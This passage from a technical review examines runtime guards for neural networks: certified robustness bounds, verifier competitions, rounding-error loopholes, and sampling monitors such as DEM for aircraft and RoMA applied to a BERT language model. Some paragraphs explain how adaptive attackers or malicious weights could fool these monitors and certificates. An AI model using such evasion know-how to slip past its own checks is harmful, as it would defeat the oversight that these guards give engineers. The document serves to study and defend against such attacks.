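The usual measure for these networks is certified accuracy, the share of test images that the network both classifies correctly and certifies at a stated distance. In *LipNeXt* (January 2026), Hu, Hu and Fredrikson reported new best results on CIFAR-10 and on ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs. Most layers of their network multiply by an orthogonal matrix, which rotates or reflects its input without stretching it. Each of these layers has a factor of exactly 1, so the product does not grow with depth. To combine information from neighbouring parts of an image, they shift some values one position sideways or vertically, because they proved that, among simple one-channel filters, only shifts (with or without a change of sign) preserve all distances. This design let them train networks with up to two billion weights.

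The table gives their figures beside those from 2021. The last column, calculated from the other two, is the false alarm rate: the share of correct answers that the network would refuse. The distance 0.14 is rounded from 36/255, the usual choice in this literature.

| Year | Images | L2 distance | Correct | Correct and certified | Correct but refused, as a share of correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
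| 2021 | MNIST | 0.3 | 99.0% | 95.7% | 3% |
| 2021 | MNIST | 1.58 | 97.0% | 62.8% | 35% |
| 2021 | CIFAR-10 | 0.14 | 77.0% | 58.4% | 24% |
| 2021 | Tiny-ImageNet | 0.14 | 35.5% | 22.4% | 37% |
| 2026 | CIFAR-10 | 0.14 | 92.7% | 81.7% | 12% |
| 2026 | Tiny-ImageNet | 0.14 | 45.5% | 35.0% | 23% |
| 2026 | ImageNet | 0.14 | 57.0% | 41.2% | 28% |
| 2026 | ImageNet | 1 | 41.0% | 22.4% | 45% |

Hu and colleagues added synthetic images to the training set for the 2026 CIFAR-10 result. Without these images, the certified accuracy was 73.2 percent.

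Five years of work halved the false alarm rate on CIFAR-10, but the distances are small. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 numbers. An alteration that changes all of them equally within an L2 distance of 0.14 can change each by only about 0.0025, less than one step on the usual scale of 256 brightness levels. An alteration to a single number can be as large as 0.14.

The same conversion allows a rough comparison with the 2020 guard. An MNIST image has 784 pixels, so an L2 distance of 1.58 covers every alteration that moves each pixel by at most 1.58/28, or 0.056 (assuming that both groups used the usual brightness scale of 0 to 1). The 2021 network certified at 1.58 therefore has a guarantee against changes of 0.05 per pixel, which the 2020 guard with a threshold of 0.010 lacks. However, it refuses 35 percent of its correct answers, while the 2020 guard rejected 3 or 4 percent. Some of this difference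 is avoidable, because the L2 guarantee also covers many other alterations. The comparison still gives an idea of how many more correct answers are refused to get a proof rather than a good record against one attack.

Some of the refusals occur because the bounds are loose. An attack lowered the accuracy of the 2021 CIFAR-10 network from 77.0 to 69.2 percent, so no sound verifier could certify more than 69.2 percent of the images. The Lipschitz bound certified 58.4 percent, which means the method may be responsible for up to 10.8 percentage points of the refusals.

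Certified accuracy doesn't measure how often accepted answers are wrong, which matters most to someone who relies on them. The 2026 network misclassifies 7.3 percent of CIFAR-10 images, and its published certified accuracy would be the same whether the guard refused all of those images or certified them all. If the guard refused them all, every accepted answer would be right. If it certified them all, about 8 percent of accepted answers would be wrong, slightly more than with no guard, because the guard would have removed only correct answers. The actual error rate is surely between the two, but to calculate it, developers would need to know what share of the misclassified images the guard refuses.

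*Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026), a tutorial on ten years of this work, describes a narrowing gap between the robustness measured using attacks and the robustness that designers can guarantee. According to *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026), the other leading approach for L2 distance is randomised smoothing, which averages a network's answers over noisy copies of the input, so its guarantee holds only with high probability.

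### What verifiers can handle now

A developer who has to guard an existing network still needs a verifier. The annual verification competition shows what kind of network people now try to verify. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) lists the networks used in 2025. The largest was an ImageNet classifier with 138 million weights, and several image classifiers had between 2.5 and 3.8 million. The list shows which networks the tools were tested on, so a network's inclusion does not mean that any tool could reach an answer.

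The number of weights is also a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. One of the benchmarks includes a network with 67 million weights but only two inputs, and in some questions about the 138-million-weight classifier, only one pixel can change. Another benchmark consists of two vision transformers, a design now common for image recognition, with at most 76,000 weights each. Its proposers used fewer layers because this design is so hard to verify, and the two networks were only about 60 percent accurate on CIFAR-10.

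The competition is less informative about speed. The proposers of each benchmark set their own time limits, up to six hours in total, which would allow 3.6 minutes each for 100 questions. In 2025 the organisers dropped the bonus for fast answers, so a tool scored the same whether it took one second or the full limit. The 2026 winner left some questions unresolved even with 1,000 seconds for each. Complete verifiers can now handle much larger networks than the 100-neuron network of 2020, but these time limits are for testing a network before deployment, and a guard for a camera has only a fraction of a second.

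Longuet and colleagues used a tool called Marabou to verify two very small networks that recognise faults in a satellite's reaction wheels, the spinning disks that turn the satellite. Each network has one hidden layer of ten neurons, and Marabou always reaches a definite answer on networks this small.

They could not verify the complete fault detector, however. Its software first estimates friction from a series of measurements, cuts the series wherever the friction jumps, and counts the sizes of the jumps in a histogram, which is the network's only input. A proof of local robustness covers small changes to the histogram, but the engineers worry about noise, missing data and slow drift in the measurements. A little noise could create or hide a jump and so change the histogram by more than the proof covers. The same caution applies to any guard that runs after a preprocessing step.

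### Rounding errors

Most robustness proofs assume that the network computes with exact real numbers. Computers store a limited number of digits and round after each operation, so the deployed network is a slightly different function. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026) shows that Lipschitz bounds are not loose enough to cover the difference. Murray tested a checker that is formally verified and does its own arithmetic exactly. Its certificates were correct for the network in exact arithmetic, but he found inputs for which the deployed network violates them.

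The rounded network has no Lipschitz bound at all. Two inputs that are almost identical can fall on different sides of a rounding threshold, and their scores then differ by a whole rounding step, however close the inputs are. Murray therefore keeps the bound for the ideal network and separately limits how far rounding can move the scores. In a simplified form, let β be the most by which rounding can move any score at any input within ε. The answer is then safe if the computed lead satisfies

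yⱼ − yᵢ > (Kᵢ + Kⱼ)ε + 4β for every rival i.

The factor is 4 because rounding can change two scores at the accepted input and two more at the altered one. The method also has to rule out overflow, where a number becomes too large to store.

How much this matters in practice depends on where the weights come from. Murray shows that an adversary who controls the weights can obtain false certificates for ordinary test images at the usual distances, so the risk is serious for anyone who downloads a network from a stranger. For developers who train their own network, rounding is more likely to matter when a lead only just passes the test, and adding the β term deals with that. The number format also matters. Hu and colleagues train in a 16-bit format, which rounds coarsely, and their certificates depend on orthogonal matrices, which a computer can store only approximately.

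Verifiers of the other kind have the same problem, and some of their developers address it. The developers of PyRAT, which came third in the 2025 competition, state in a description reproduced by Kaulen and colleagues that its bounds remain valid under floating-point arithmetic. The competition tests this only partially. If a tool reports a counterexample, the organisers can run the network on it and see whether the answer changes. A claimed proof is harder to check, because they can show it is false only if someone has a counterexample. The 2025 competition did include SoundnessBench, a benchmark for testing the verifiers themselves.

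### Stable answers can still be wrong

An input can pass a correctly proved robustness check and still get an absurd answer if it is unlike the training data. Suppose the toy network's training inputs all lay between 0 and 1, and a faulty sensor reports (50, 1). The score of A is 99 and the radius is 33, so the input easily passes any sensible threshold. The radius grows with distance from the boundary, whether or not the training data contained anything similar. Pixel values have fixed limits, so images cannot be this far from the training data, but an image of static can still lie well inside the region of some digit. Liu and colleagues left such images out and called this a practical assumption.

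Globally robust networks do not solve this either. Leino and colleagues want refusals to occur on inputs unlike the real data, but their training only discourages refusals on real data and includes no examples where refusing is the correct answer.

The standard reply is to add a second guard that detects unfamiliar inputs. Torpmann-Hagen, Riegler and colleagues (2025), in *Runtime Verification for Deep Learning Systems*, point out that a network's measured accuracy carries over only to data from the same source as its training data. They cite a medical example in which a change of hospital or lighting made networks miss more polyps. Their framework uses detectors of such shifts as a proxy for correctness, and they suggest testing a detector on artificially altered data before relying on it. These detectors address a problem that no robustness check can solve, but their results are statistical.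 A system with both guards can therefore prove that its answer is stable but only estimate whether the input is familiar.

A network's answer can also stay the same when it should change. If someone extends a stroke so that a 3 becomes an 8, a network that still outputs "3" with a large radius is wrong. A large enough threshold makes such errors unavoidable. If brightness ranges from 0 to 1, every image lies within 0.5 of the same uniform grey, so a network with a radius of 0.5 at every image would have to give the same answer to all of them.

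Researchers sometimes choose distances this large. Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, cites a detector whose developers claimed success on MNIST against L2 perturbations of up to 8.9, which is more than the average distance from an MNIST image to the nearest image of a different digit.

For images, the answer is to set the threshold so small that no change within it would alter the label a person gives. Leino and colleagues prove that if a network is locally robust at two inputs for a distance ε and labels them differently, the inputs are more than 2ε apart. The distance between the classes in the data therefore limits how large a useful threshold can be.

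For a controller, even a small change in the input can alter the right action, as when a queue goes from one waiting job to none, so it is better to verify a property other than robustness. One network in the 2025 competition estimates how much longer an aircraft component will last. Kaulen and colleagues describe checking whether its estimate moves in the right direction when the inputs shift by 5 to 20 percent, and whether it stays in an expected range for certain inputs. For both properties, engineers need to know what the output should do, and they use the same kind of knowledge to write override rules.

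### Rejections without a real mistake nearby

The opposite problem arises when an input is ambiguous. A carelessly written digit may pass for a 4 or a 9, and a tiny change can switch the network's answer from one to the other. The check then rejects the image even though neither answer would be a mistake. *False Positives in Robustness Checking of Neural Networks* (Afzal, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) measured how common this is. The team ran α,β-CROWN, the winning tool of the 2025 competition, on about 1,000 images at a time and collected counterexamples, which are altered images for which the network changed its answer. They counted a counterexample as a false positive if the new answer was an acceptable reading of the altered image.

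Thousands of images were too many to judge by eye, so a panel of other networks judged most of them. For MNIST, a label counted as acceptable if at least three of nine networks chose it, and for CIFAR-10 if at least four of thirteen did. By this standard, 6.9 percent of the MNIST counterexamples and 1.95 percent of the CIFAR-10 ones were false positives. Those figures match only the first setting in each published table. The counts over all settings give 5.7 percent for MNIST and 3.4 percent for CIFAR-10.

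Afzal and colleagues then judged the counterexamples from the first setting themselves and often disagreed with the panel. For MNIST, at a distance of 0.03, the panel had classed 48 of the 695 counterexamples as false positives and the other 647 as genuine. Afzal and colleagues overturned 13 of the 48 and found 44 more false positives among the 647. This makes 79 false positives, or 11.4 percent, although they state 12.86 percent. For CIFAR-10 the corresponding figure is 5.7 percent.

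The proposed remedy lets the answer vary within a set of labels. The panel lists the acceptable labels for the original image, and the verifier then looks only for alterations that push the answer outside that list. With this change, 22 of the remaining 682 counterexamples in the first MNIST setting, or 3.2 percent, were false positives. But the number of images the verifier could prove robust rose only from 294 to 307. Evidently, for most of the ambiguous images, the verifier found a real mistake nearby once it could no longer stop at the harmless one. If the 13 newly proven images and the 22 remaining false positives are the cases without a real mistake nearby, only about 5 percent of the original rejections were unjustified.

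In a guard, the remedy weakens the guarantee from "the answer stays the same" to "the answer stays on the list", which is of little use to a mail sorter that has to choose between 4 and 9. It also requires running nine more networks for each image, and the guard inherits their mistakes. A careful system might hand ambiguous images to a person anyway. The experiment points to a larger problem for this network, which was not trained for robustness. At a distance of 0.03, the standard check would reject about 70 percent of the images, nearly all because the network makes genuine mistakes on nearby inputs.

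### Attackers who know the check

An alteration within the proven distance cannot produce an accepted answer that differs from the one for the original input, whatever the attacker knows. A guard may still do well beyond that distance, as the 2020 results against FGSM suggest. However, Tramèr proved that detecting altered images is closely related to classifying them correctly, so detection may not be much easier.

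He calls a detector robust on an original x for a distance ε if it accepts x with the right label and, for every altered input within ε, either rejects it or gives it the right label. Suppose such a detector exists. It can serve as the basis for a classifier that never rejects anything:

1. Run the detector on the input, and if it accepts, output its label.
2. If it rejects, search within ε/2 of the input for another input that the detector accepts, and output the label of that one.

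This classifier is right whenever the attacker has moved x by at most ε/2. The search always finds an input that the detector accepts, because the detector accepts x itself, which is within ε/2 of the altered input. Any input the search finds is also within ε/2 of the altered input, and therefore within ε of x, where the detector gives no wrong labels. A robust detector for distance ε therefore yields a robust classifier for ε/2. Tramèr compares this to error-correcting codes, where a code that can detect a given number of errors can correct half as many.

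The proof also works in reverse, and the detector it produces is the robustness check. The detector starts from a classifier that is right everywhere within ε/2 of an original, and it rejects every input for which the classifier gives a different answer somewhere within ε/2. By the overlap argument, it accepts no wrong answer within ε of the original. It also rejects every image on which the classifier is correct but not robust, so its accuracy on unaltered images is only as high as the classifier's accuracy under attack. The refusals in the table of certified accuracies occur for the same reason.

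Turning a detector into a classifier this way is impractical for a deep network, because searching a whole neighbourhood for an accepted input is intractable. A fast and robust detector could therefore exist even if no fast and equally robust classifier does. Tramèr accepts this but doubts that this makes robust detection easier, because the construction needs no additional training data, and data seems to be what robust classifiers lack. As evidence, he notes that networks trained on adversarial examples can reach 100 percent accuracy under attack on their CIFAR-10 training images and still do far worse on new ones. But he says he does not know whether more computation could make up for less data.

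Tramèr's theorem gives a quick test of published claims. One group claimed 75 percent robust accuracy for a CIFAR-10 detector at an L2 distance of 2.9. This implies a classifier with 75 percent robust accuracy at half that distance, 1.45, where the best classifier known at the time had 30 percent. Of the 14 detectors Tramèr examined, 12 implied classifiers far better than any in existence. He thinks the main reason for these implausible results is that most of the developers had tested against fixed attacks and not against attackers who adapt to the detector. Results for methods with proofs fit the theorem well. The best certified classifier he cites had 39 percent robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 for changes of up to 4/255 per pixel, and the best certified detector had 37 percent at twice that distance.

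Liu and colleagues' MNIST guard passes this test. Tramèr estimates a detector's robust error by adding its false alarm rate, its miss rate and the network's ordinary error rate. For a threshold of 0.010 and FGSM at 0.1, these are about 3, 5 and 1.4 percent, which implies a classifier with roughly 90 percent robust accuracy at 0.05. The claim is plausible, since the best MNIST classifier he cites reaches 94 percent at 0.25. However, the estimate assumes that FGSM is the worst possible attack, and FGSM is not designed to give its examples a large radius. Against an attacker who aims for a large radius, the proof for this threshold covers only alterations up to 0.020.

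## Estimating robustness by sampling: aircraft and language-model studies

A sampling guard only has to be able to run the network, while a verifier needs the network's weights and has to support every type of layer in it. The guard makes many randomly altered copies of the input, runs the network on each, and counts how often the answer stays the same. This works on networks far too large to verify, but it gives an estimate instead of a proof. Katz, Levy and colleagues (2024) proposed a guard of this kind for aircraft in *DEM*, and two of the same researchers later tested a related method on language models.

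The guard estimates the input's probabilistic local robustness, or PLR, which is the share of all inputs within a distance ε that get the same answer as the input itself:

PLR(x) = P( f(y) = f(x) ), where y is a random input with max |yᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ ε.

Every y within that distance is equally likely. A network that is locally robust at x for ε has a PLR of 1 there.

The toy network, which outputs A when 2x₁ − x₂ is positive, shows how the PLR differs from a robustness radius. At (0.3, 0.5) with ε = 0.1, a quarter of the surrounding square gets the answer B, so the PLR is 0.75. The input (0.6, 0.4) has a radius of 0.267, so at ε = 0.27 an adversary can just change the answer to B. But the inputs that get B fill only about 1/11,700 of the square, in one corner. A guard that drew 1,000 random points would miss this corner 92 percent of the time and see only the answer A.

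### A thousand matching answers and one failure in a billion

If all 1,000 random copies match, the 95 percent upper bound on disagreement is about 0.3 percent, by the same arithmetic as for 100 detections out of 100. When all n copies match, the bound is close to 3/n.

The aviation guidance cited by Katz and colleagues sets a much lower limit, accepting an "extremely improbable" failure if its likelihood is no more than 10⁻⁹, or one in a billion, per hour of operation. To get the bound on disagreement that low, a guard would need about three billion matching answers for a single image. Even then, the two figures wouldn't be directly comparable, because the aviation limit is a rate of failures per hour and the guard's bound is a share of altered copies. To convert between them, an engineer would have to know how many decisions the system makes in an hour, how often something disturbs its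 input, and how often a changed answer leads to a failure.

Random sampling is also a poor guide to what an attacker can do, and it gets worse as inputs get larger. Suppose the chosen label's lead depends linearly on n numbers, all with slopes of the same size w. An attacker who may change each number by up to ε can reduce the lead by nwε. Random changes mostly cancel out, so their combined effect has a standard deviation of only wε√(n/3). The attacker's effect is therefore √(3n) standard deviations, or 96 for the 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR-10 image. If the lead is six standard deviations, about one random copy in a billion gets a different label, but an attacker can change the label with a sixteenth of the permitted change. Real networks are not linear, but the example shows that even a PLR good enough for an aircraft would not protect against deliberate alterations.

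### How DEM decides

Safety engineers set a permissible probability of failure for each subsystem of an aircraft, and the designers must show that the subsystem meets this limit. Katz and colleagues argue that no available method can show this precisely enough for a neural network of realistic size. The guidelines for airborne software have five levels, from E up to A, where a failure may kill people. Earlier work discussed certifying networks to levels D and C, but nobody had reached A. Katz and colleagues propose the DNN Enable Monitor (DEM), which checks each of the network's answers separately and passes the doubtful ones to a human expert. They hope it will eventually satisfy level A.

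DEM makes 1,000 randomly altered copies of an image and counts the "hits", the copies that get the same label as the image. It accepts the label if the number of hits is above a threshold and flags the image otherwise. The guard needs only the network's labels, not its weights or scores. Like the robustness check, it relies on an assumption about where wrong answers lie. Katz and colleagues describe an adversarial example as a "glitch", surrounded by inputs that get other labels.

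Everything then depends on the sampling distance and the threshold. If the distance is too small, nearly all the copies match, whether or not someone has tampered with the image. If it is too large, even an unaltered image loses its label. Katz and colleagues choose both settings by brute force. They collect genuine images, which the network classifies correctly, and adversarial examples made from them. They then try 150 distances from 0.001 to 0.15 with every possible threshold, and keep the pair with the highest value of

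0.3 · (share of genuine images accepted) + 0.7 · (share of adversarial examples caught).

They chose the larger weight because they consider accepting an attack much worse than raising a false alarm. They repeat the search for each label because the labels respond differently to noise. When the network labels an image "frog", DEM uses the distance and threshold for frogs, even if the image is an altered picture of a cat.

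With 1,000 altered copies per image, DEM is fast enough for live use. Katz and colleagues report that their laptop analysed each "sample" in less than 0.003 seconds, but do not say whether a sample is an image or one altered copy. The calibration time gives an upper limit on the time per copy. For the label with the most data, calibration took less than four hours and must have covered about 2,800 images at 150 distances with 1,000 copies each, or roughly 420 million runs of the network. At that rate, 1,000 copies take no more than 0.035 seconds, so DEM could keep up with a camera that delivers 28 images a second. A bound of one in a billion needs three billion copies, which could take up to 29 hours per image.

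### Results on CIFAR-10

The tests used CIFAR-10 photographs, not aircraft data. Katz and colleagues trained two standard networks on them, ResNet and VGG-16, which reached accuracies of 88.35 and 83.75 percent. For each network, they removed the test images it misclassified, then used 80 percent of the rest for calibration and 20 percent for evaluation. They made the adversarial examples with projected gradient descent (PGD), which takes repeated small steps like those of FGSM while staying within a set distance of the original image. That distance was 0.005, slightly more than one of the usual 256 brightness levels.

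For comparison, they ran a detector called LID, short for local intrinsic dimension. It takes the values of neurons inside the network and uses a regression model to predict whether the input is adversarial. They trained one LID detector per label because this worked slightly better than a single detector for all ten. The table gives the results for ResNet, with simple averages over the labels for both networks at the bottom.

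| Label | DEM: genuine accepted | DEM: attacks caught | LID: genuine accepted | LID: attacks caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airplane | 63% | 92% | 81% | 54% |
| Car | 65% | 94% | 80% | 43% |
| Bird | 79% | 91% | 80% | 44% |
| Cat | 51% | 91% | 74% | 52% |
| Deer | 80% | 93% | 76% | 47% |
| Dog | 56% | 91% | 74% | 44% |
| Frog | 99% | 99% | 76% | 54% |
| Horse | 65% | 88% | 84% | 44% |
| Ship | 88% | 96% | 79% | 57% |
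| Truck | 86% | 95% | 83% | 45% |
| Average, ResNet | 73% | 93% | 79% | 48% |
| Average, VGG-16 | 73% | 91% | 88% | 39% |

DEM catches about twice as many attacks as LID, but it also rejects more genuine images. It rejects 27 percent on both networks, while LID rejects about 21 percent on ResNet and 12 or 13 percent on VGG-16. Katz and colleagues call LID's record on genuine images "slightly better", which is accurate for ResNet but understates the difference on VGG-16.

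Some of DEM's advantage comes from the weight of 0.7, which pushes its thresholds towards catching attacks. With a stricter threshold, LID would also have caught more attacks but raised more false alarms, so results at several thresholds would have been a better comparison. But the choice of threshold probably doesn't explain the whole gap. If both kinds of mistake count equally, DEM averages 83 percent on ResNet and LID averages 64 percent, while random guessing would average 50 percent.

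Results differ more between labels than between the two networks. DEM almost never makes a mistake on "frog", but it rejects about half of the genuine images labelled "cat".

### Errors and attacks missing from the test

Katz and colleagues removed the misclassified images, which left no natural errors in the study. ResNet misclassifies 1,165 of the 10,000 ordinary test images (11.65 percent), and the study doesn't report how many of these DEM would catch. The detection rates for attacks are a poor substitute, because the 2020 digit guard caught far fewer natural errors than attacks. Katz and colleagues could easily have tested the misclassified images, since they already had them and each needed only 1,000 more runs of the network.

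The calibration and evaluation attacks were also of the same type and strength, so the evaluation shows that the thresholds carry over to new images but not whether they carry over to new attacks. An attacker who knew about DEM could search for an altered image whose random copies mostly keep the wrong label. DEM can't rule out such an image at any distance, whereas a passed robustness check guarantees the same answer within its threshold. Tramèr's warning about detectors tested only against fixed attacks therefore applies to DEM.

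These gaps affect what Katz and colleagues claim about aviation. In their introduction, they write that success rates for some labels are "sufficiently high to meet the aerospace regulatory requirements". They later write that the results "as a whole, do not meet the aerospace certification standards", because of the weaker labels.

Even the first claim is hard to defend. For "frog", the best label, DEM missed about 1 percent of the 452 attacks, which is four or five images. With a sample of this size, the true miss rate could be as high as about 2.5 percent. If the rate is 1 percent and each missed attack causes a failure, attacks would have to come less than once in ten million hours to keep the system within one failure per billion hours. The natural errors are a bigger obstacle. If a system made one decision an hour and ResNet's error rate held, DEM could miss no more than about one natural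 error in 100 million, and the study doesn't establish that it catches even half of them.

### The "unknown" verdict

A second version of DEM has two thresholds. It accepts an image with many hits, marks one with few hits as adversarial, and returns "unknown" for anything in between. A human expert then inspects only the unknowns. The user states how precise each verdict must be, and the program looks for the distance and thresholds that meet this requirement while leaving as few images as possible unknown. Precision is the share of verdicts of a given kind that are correct, so a precision of 80 percent for "adversarial" means that one in five images marked adversarial is genuine.

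Katz and colleagues set precision targets of 85 percent for "genuine" verdicts and 80 percent for "adversarial" ones. Ten labels, two networks and two verdicts gave 40 results, 13 of which fell below the target. The program had met its targets on the calibration images, which it used to choose the thresholds, but it lost some precision on new images.

The published figures also make it possible to work out how often ResNet's guard returned each verdict.

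| Images | Accepted | "Unknown" | Marked adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine, labelled "cat" | 41% | 38% | 21% |
| Adversarial, labelled "cat" | 4% | 27% | 69% |
| Genuine, labelled "frog" | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Adversarial, labelled "frog" | 14% | 0% | 86% |

For "cat", the third verdict works as intended and sends many of the difficult images to the expert. But the guard still marks a fifth of the genuine cats as adversarial, and a human no longer checks these. The new version is worse than the old one for "frog", where it accepts 14 percent of the attacks, up from 1 percent. This happens because the program keeps lowering the threshold for "genuine" as long as precision stays above the 85 percent target. It loses precision that the simple version already had, and in return accepts the last 1 percent of genuine frogs. The band between the two thresholds is also almost empty for "bird",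 "deer", "ship" and "truck", so the expert would see almost no images for half of the labels.

### When attacks are rare

These precision figures depend on an assumption about how common attacks are. Let r_a be the share of attacks that the guard catches, r_g the share of genuine images it accepts, and q the share of attacks among all inputs. The share of alarms that are real is

q · r_a / ( q · r_a + (1 − q) · (1 − r_g) ).

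Katz and colleagues calculate r_a / (r_a + 1 − r_g), which is the same formula with q set to one half. In other words, they assume that every second image is an attack. (In their evaluation data for ResNet, attacks were even more common, with 4,109 against 1,770 genuine images.)

For "frog", the simple version caught 99 percent of attacks and accepted 99 percent of genuine images. If half of the inputs are attacks, 99 percent of its alarms are correct. If one input in 1,000 is an attack, the guard catches 0.99 attacks and raises 9.99 false alarms per 1,000 inputs, so only about 9 percent of its alarms are correct. For "cat", the same change in attack rate lowers the share of correct alarms from 65 percent to about 0.2 percent, or one real attack for every 540 false alarms.

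One attack per 1,000 inputs is still a high rate for an aircraft in normal service. Even at that rate, the false alarm rate for "frog" would have to fall from 1 percent to 0.1 percent for half of the alarms to be real attacks. The evaluation set has only 183 genuine images with this label, far too few to measure a rate that low. Some of the other alarms would be useful because they would flag natural errors, but those errors were removed from the data, so the number of useful alarms is unknown.

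### RoMA and the runner-up's score

DEM keeps only the label of each altered copy and discards the scores. An older method, RoMA (Robustness Measurement and Assessment), uses the scores to estimate disagreement too rare to appear in the sample. Levy and Katz introduced it in 2021 for image classifiers. *Towards Robust LLMs* (Levy, Ashrov and Katz, 2025) applied it to a language model that sorts sentences into two classes. The peer-reviewed version, *Statistical Runtime Verification for LLMs via Robustness Estimation* (Levy, Ashrov and Katz, 2026), presents this as a test of whether RoMA could monitor a language model while it runs.

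RoMA records the runner-up label's score on each altered copy. In a classifier with two labels whose scores add up to 1, the answer changes when the runner-up's score passes 0.5. Suppose this score averages 0.20 over 1,000 copies, with a standard deviation of 0.06, and never gets near 0.5. If the scores follow a normal distribution, 0.5 is five standard deviations above the average, and about one copy in 3.5 million would cross it. Counting label changes in the same sample would show only that the answer probably changes on fewer than 0.3 percent of copies.

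The method therefore has to check that the scores are normal. RoMA uses the Anderson–Darling test, which compares the sample with a normal curve and gives extra weight to the two ends. If the scores fail, RoMA applies the Box–Cox transformation, which replaces each score s with

(s^λ − 1) / λ, or log s if λ = 0,

and chooses λ to bring the result as close to a normal curve as possible. RoMA can then use the normal curve on the transformed scale, with the limit of 0.5 transformed in the same way.

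A sample of 1,000 seldom contains a value more than four standard deviations from the average. The test can therefore confirm the shape of the curve only where the sample has points, and the estimate of one in 3.5 million comes from farther out in the tail. If the true distribution has a slightly longer tail, the real figure could be many times higher, and the test would probably not detect the difference. This weakness is most serious for the very small probabilities that make RoMA attractive.

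### Comparison with exact counting

To test RoMA's accuracy, Levy and colleagues compared it with Exact Count, an algorithm that keeps splitting the input space until it can prove that each piece either entirely satisfies or entirely violates a given property. Adding up the sizes of the pieces of each kind gives the exact PLR. Exact Count finished within 24 hours on six small artificial networks.

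| Network | Exact PLR | RoMA's estimate | Exact Count's time | RoMA's time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2_20 | 79.12% | 79.24% | 794 s | 487 s |
| 2_56 | 44.56% | 45.56% | 374 s | 458 s |
| 2_68 | 31.80% | 32.06% | 211 s | 466 s |
| 5_09 | 89.40% | 90.36% | 2,636 s | 467 s |
| 5_50 | 49.67% | 49.52% | 3,696 s | 486 s |
| 5_95 | 4.65% | 4.59% | 3,561 s | 444 s |

All six estimates are within one percentage point of the exact value, a claim Levy and colleagues repeat in the peer-reviewed version. But none of the networks has a PLR above 90 percent, so at least a tenth of the copies disagree, and a guard can count them without using a normal curve. At a PLR of 50 percent, counting has a standard error of 1.6 points with 1,000 copies and 0.5 points with 10,000. An error of one point is also too large to distinguish a disagreement rate of one in a thousand from one in a billion. RoMA overestimated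 the robustness of four of the six networks, which is the unsafe direction.

The claim that RoMA cuts verification "from hours to minutes" also needs a qualification. Exact Count was faster on two of the six networks, and its longest completed run took just over an hour. The hours come from runs that reached the 24-hour limit, on another artificial network and five networks from ACAS Xu, an aircraft collision avoidance system. RoMA took 10 to 16 minutes on each ACAS Xu network and estimated PLRs of 97 to 99 percent. These networks are closer to what a guard would meet in practice, with far less disagreement than most of the artificial ones, but there are no exact values to check the estimates against. The experiment does show that RoMA's running time stays roughly level, while Exact Count's can grow to 24 hours or more.

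### Changed words and misspellings

The language model was BERT, a 2018 design with 110 million weights, trained to decide whether a sentence expresses a positive or negative opinion. Levy and colleagues compared two saved versions, the best one reached during training and the final one, on the 1,821 test sentences in SST-2, a standard dataset.

The researchers had to decide what counts as a small change to a sentence, because text has no pixels whose brightness they could adjust. In the first experiment, they replaced words at random positions with similar ones. They measured similarity with Word2Vec, which represents each word as a list of numbers and gives similar lists to words that occur in similar contexts. Each replacement needed a similarity of at least 0.65, and they generated up to 1,000 variants of each sentence.

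On average, the best model kept the right answer on 97.18 percent of the variants, and the final model on 96.60 percent. The best model was more robust on negative sentences than on positive ones, and the final model was more robust on positive ones, but the best model scored higher in both categories. Levy and colleagues conclude that robustness varies by category in language models as it does in image classifiers, so a single threshold may not suit both answers. They report no margins of error, and the gap between the models is only about half a percentage point.

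Word2Vec is a doubtful measure of what counts as a small change here, because opposites such as "good" and "bad" occur in similar contexts and can end up with similar numbers. Swapping one for the other should change the answer, but the method would count that correct change as a lack of robustness. Afzal and colleagues found the same fault in robustness checks on ambiguous digits. It could be more common in opinions about films, where a single word often determines the answer.

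The runner-up's scores were normally distributed for 81.60 percent of sentences with the best model and 75.07 percent with the final one. If the researchers used the usual 5 percent cut-off, about 90 of the 1,821 sentences would fail the normality test by chance even if all the scores were normal, but 335 and 454 failed. A monitor that relies on the normal curve would therefore have no valid estimate for about one sentence in five with the best model and one in four with the final one. *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models*, by Rauba, Wei and Van Der Schaar, bases its method on hypothesis tests of the responses themselves. The method produces a p-value and a measure of the size of the change, and it controls the error rate when an auditor tries many alterations.

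The second experiment used misspellings, made by replacing one character at a time with every other letter of the alphabet. The scores were not normally distributed even after the transformation. One-letter changes are few enough to try them all, so Levy and colleagues could check the sampled result against the complete one. With 500 variants of each of 500 sentences, the average robustness was 94.44 percent for the best model and 93.94 percent for the final one. With every variant of all 1,821 sentences, it was 94.61 and 93.84 percent. Levy and colleagues take the close match as a sign that RoMA can be informative even when scores are not normally distributed. It is also evidence that simple counting is enough to estimate an average over many sentences, so the normal curve is unnecessary for that purpose.

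People who mistype are more likely to hit a neighbouring key than a random letter. *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models* (2025) tests 18 open models with typing errors from a generator based on keyboard layouts and typing patterns. Human judges assessed the generator's output for realism. A PLR is always a share of a chosen set of alterations, so a score for random letters may not hold for the errors that users make. Images have the same problem. Levy and colleagues justify random sampling with examples such as a scratched camera lens, but a scratch changes a line of adjacent pixels together, while DEM's sampling changes every pixel independently.

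### Whether RoMA could guard a language model

The language-model study measured robustness in a way that might later be built into a guard, but it did not test whether low robustness reveals wrong answers. Levy and colleagues set no threshold for rejecting a sentence, and report neither a detection rate nor a false alarm rate. The average of 97 percent doesn't show whether the measure would work as a guard, because a guard has to tell individual sentences apart. Their experiment had already produced most of the data needed to compare the robustness scores of sentences that BERT classified correctly with the scores of those it got wrong, as Liu and colleagues did with the radii of digits.

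The word experiment took less than 36 minutes for all 1,821 test sentences, or about 1.2 seconds per sentence on a graphics card. The misspelling experiment took between 615 and 660 minutes, or 20 to 22 seconds per sentence. Either is fast enough for sorting customer reviews overnight. In a live conversation, a one-second delay might be tolerable, but 20 seconds would not be. BERT is also very small by current standards, so larger models would probably take longer. Running the altered copies in parallel would reduce the delay, but each answer would still need up to 1,000 extra runs. RoMA also needs the model's confidence scores, so it can't monitor a service that returns only text.

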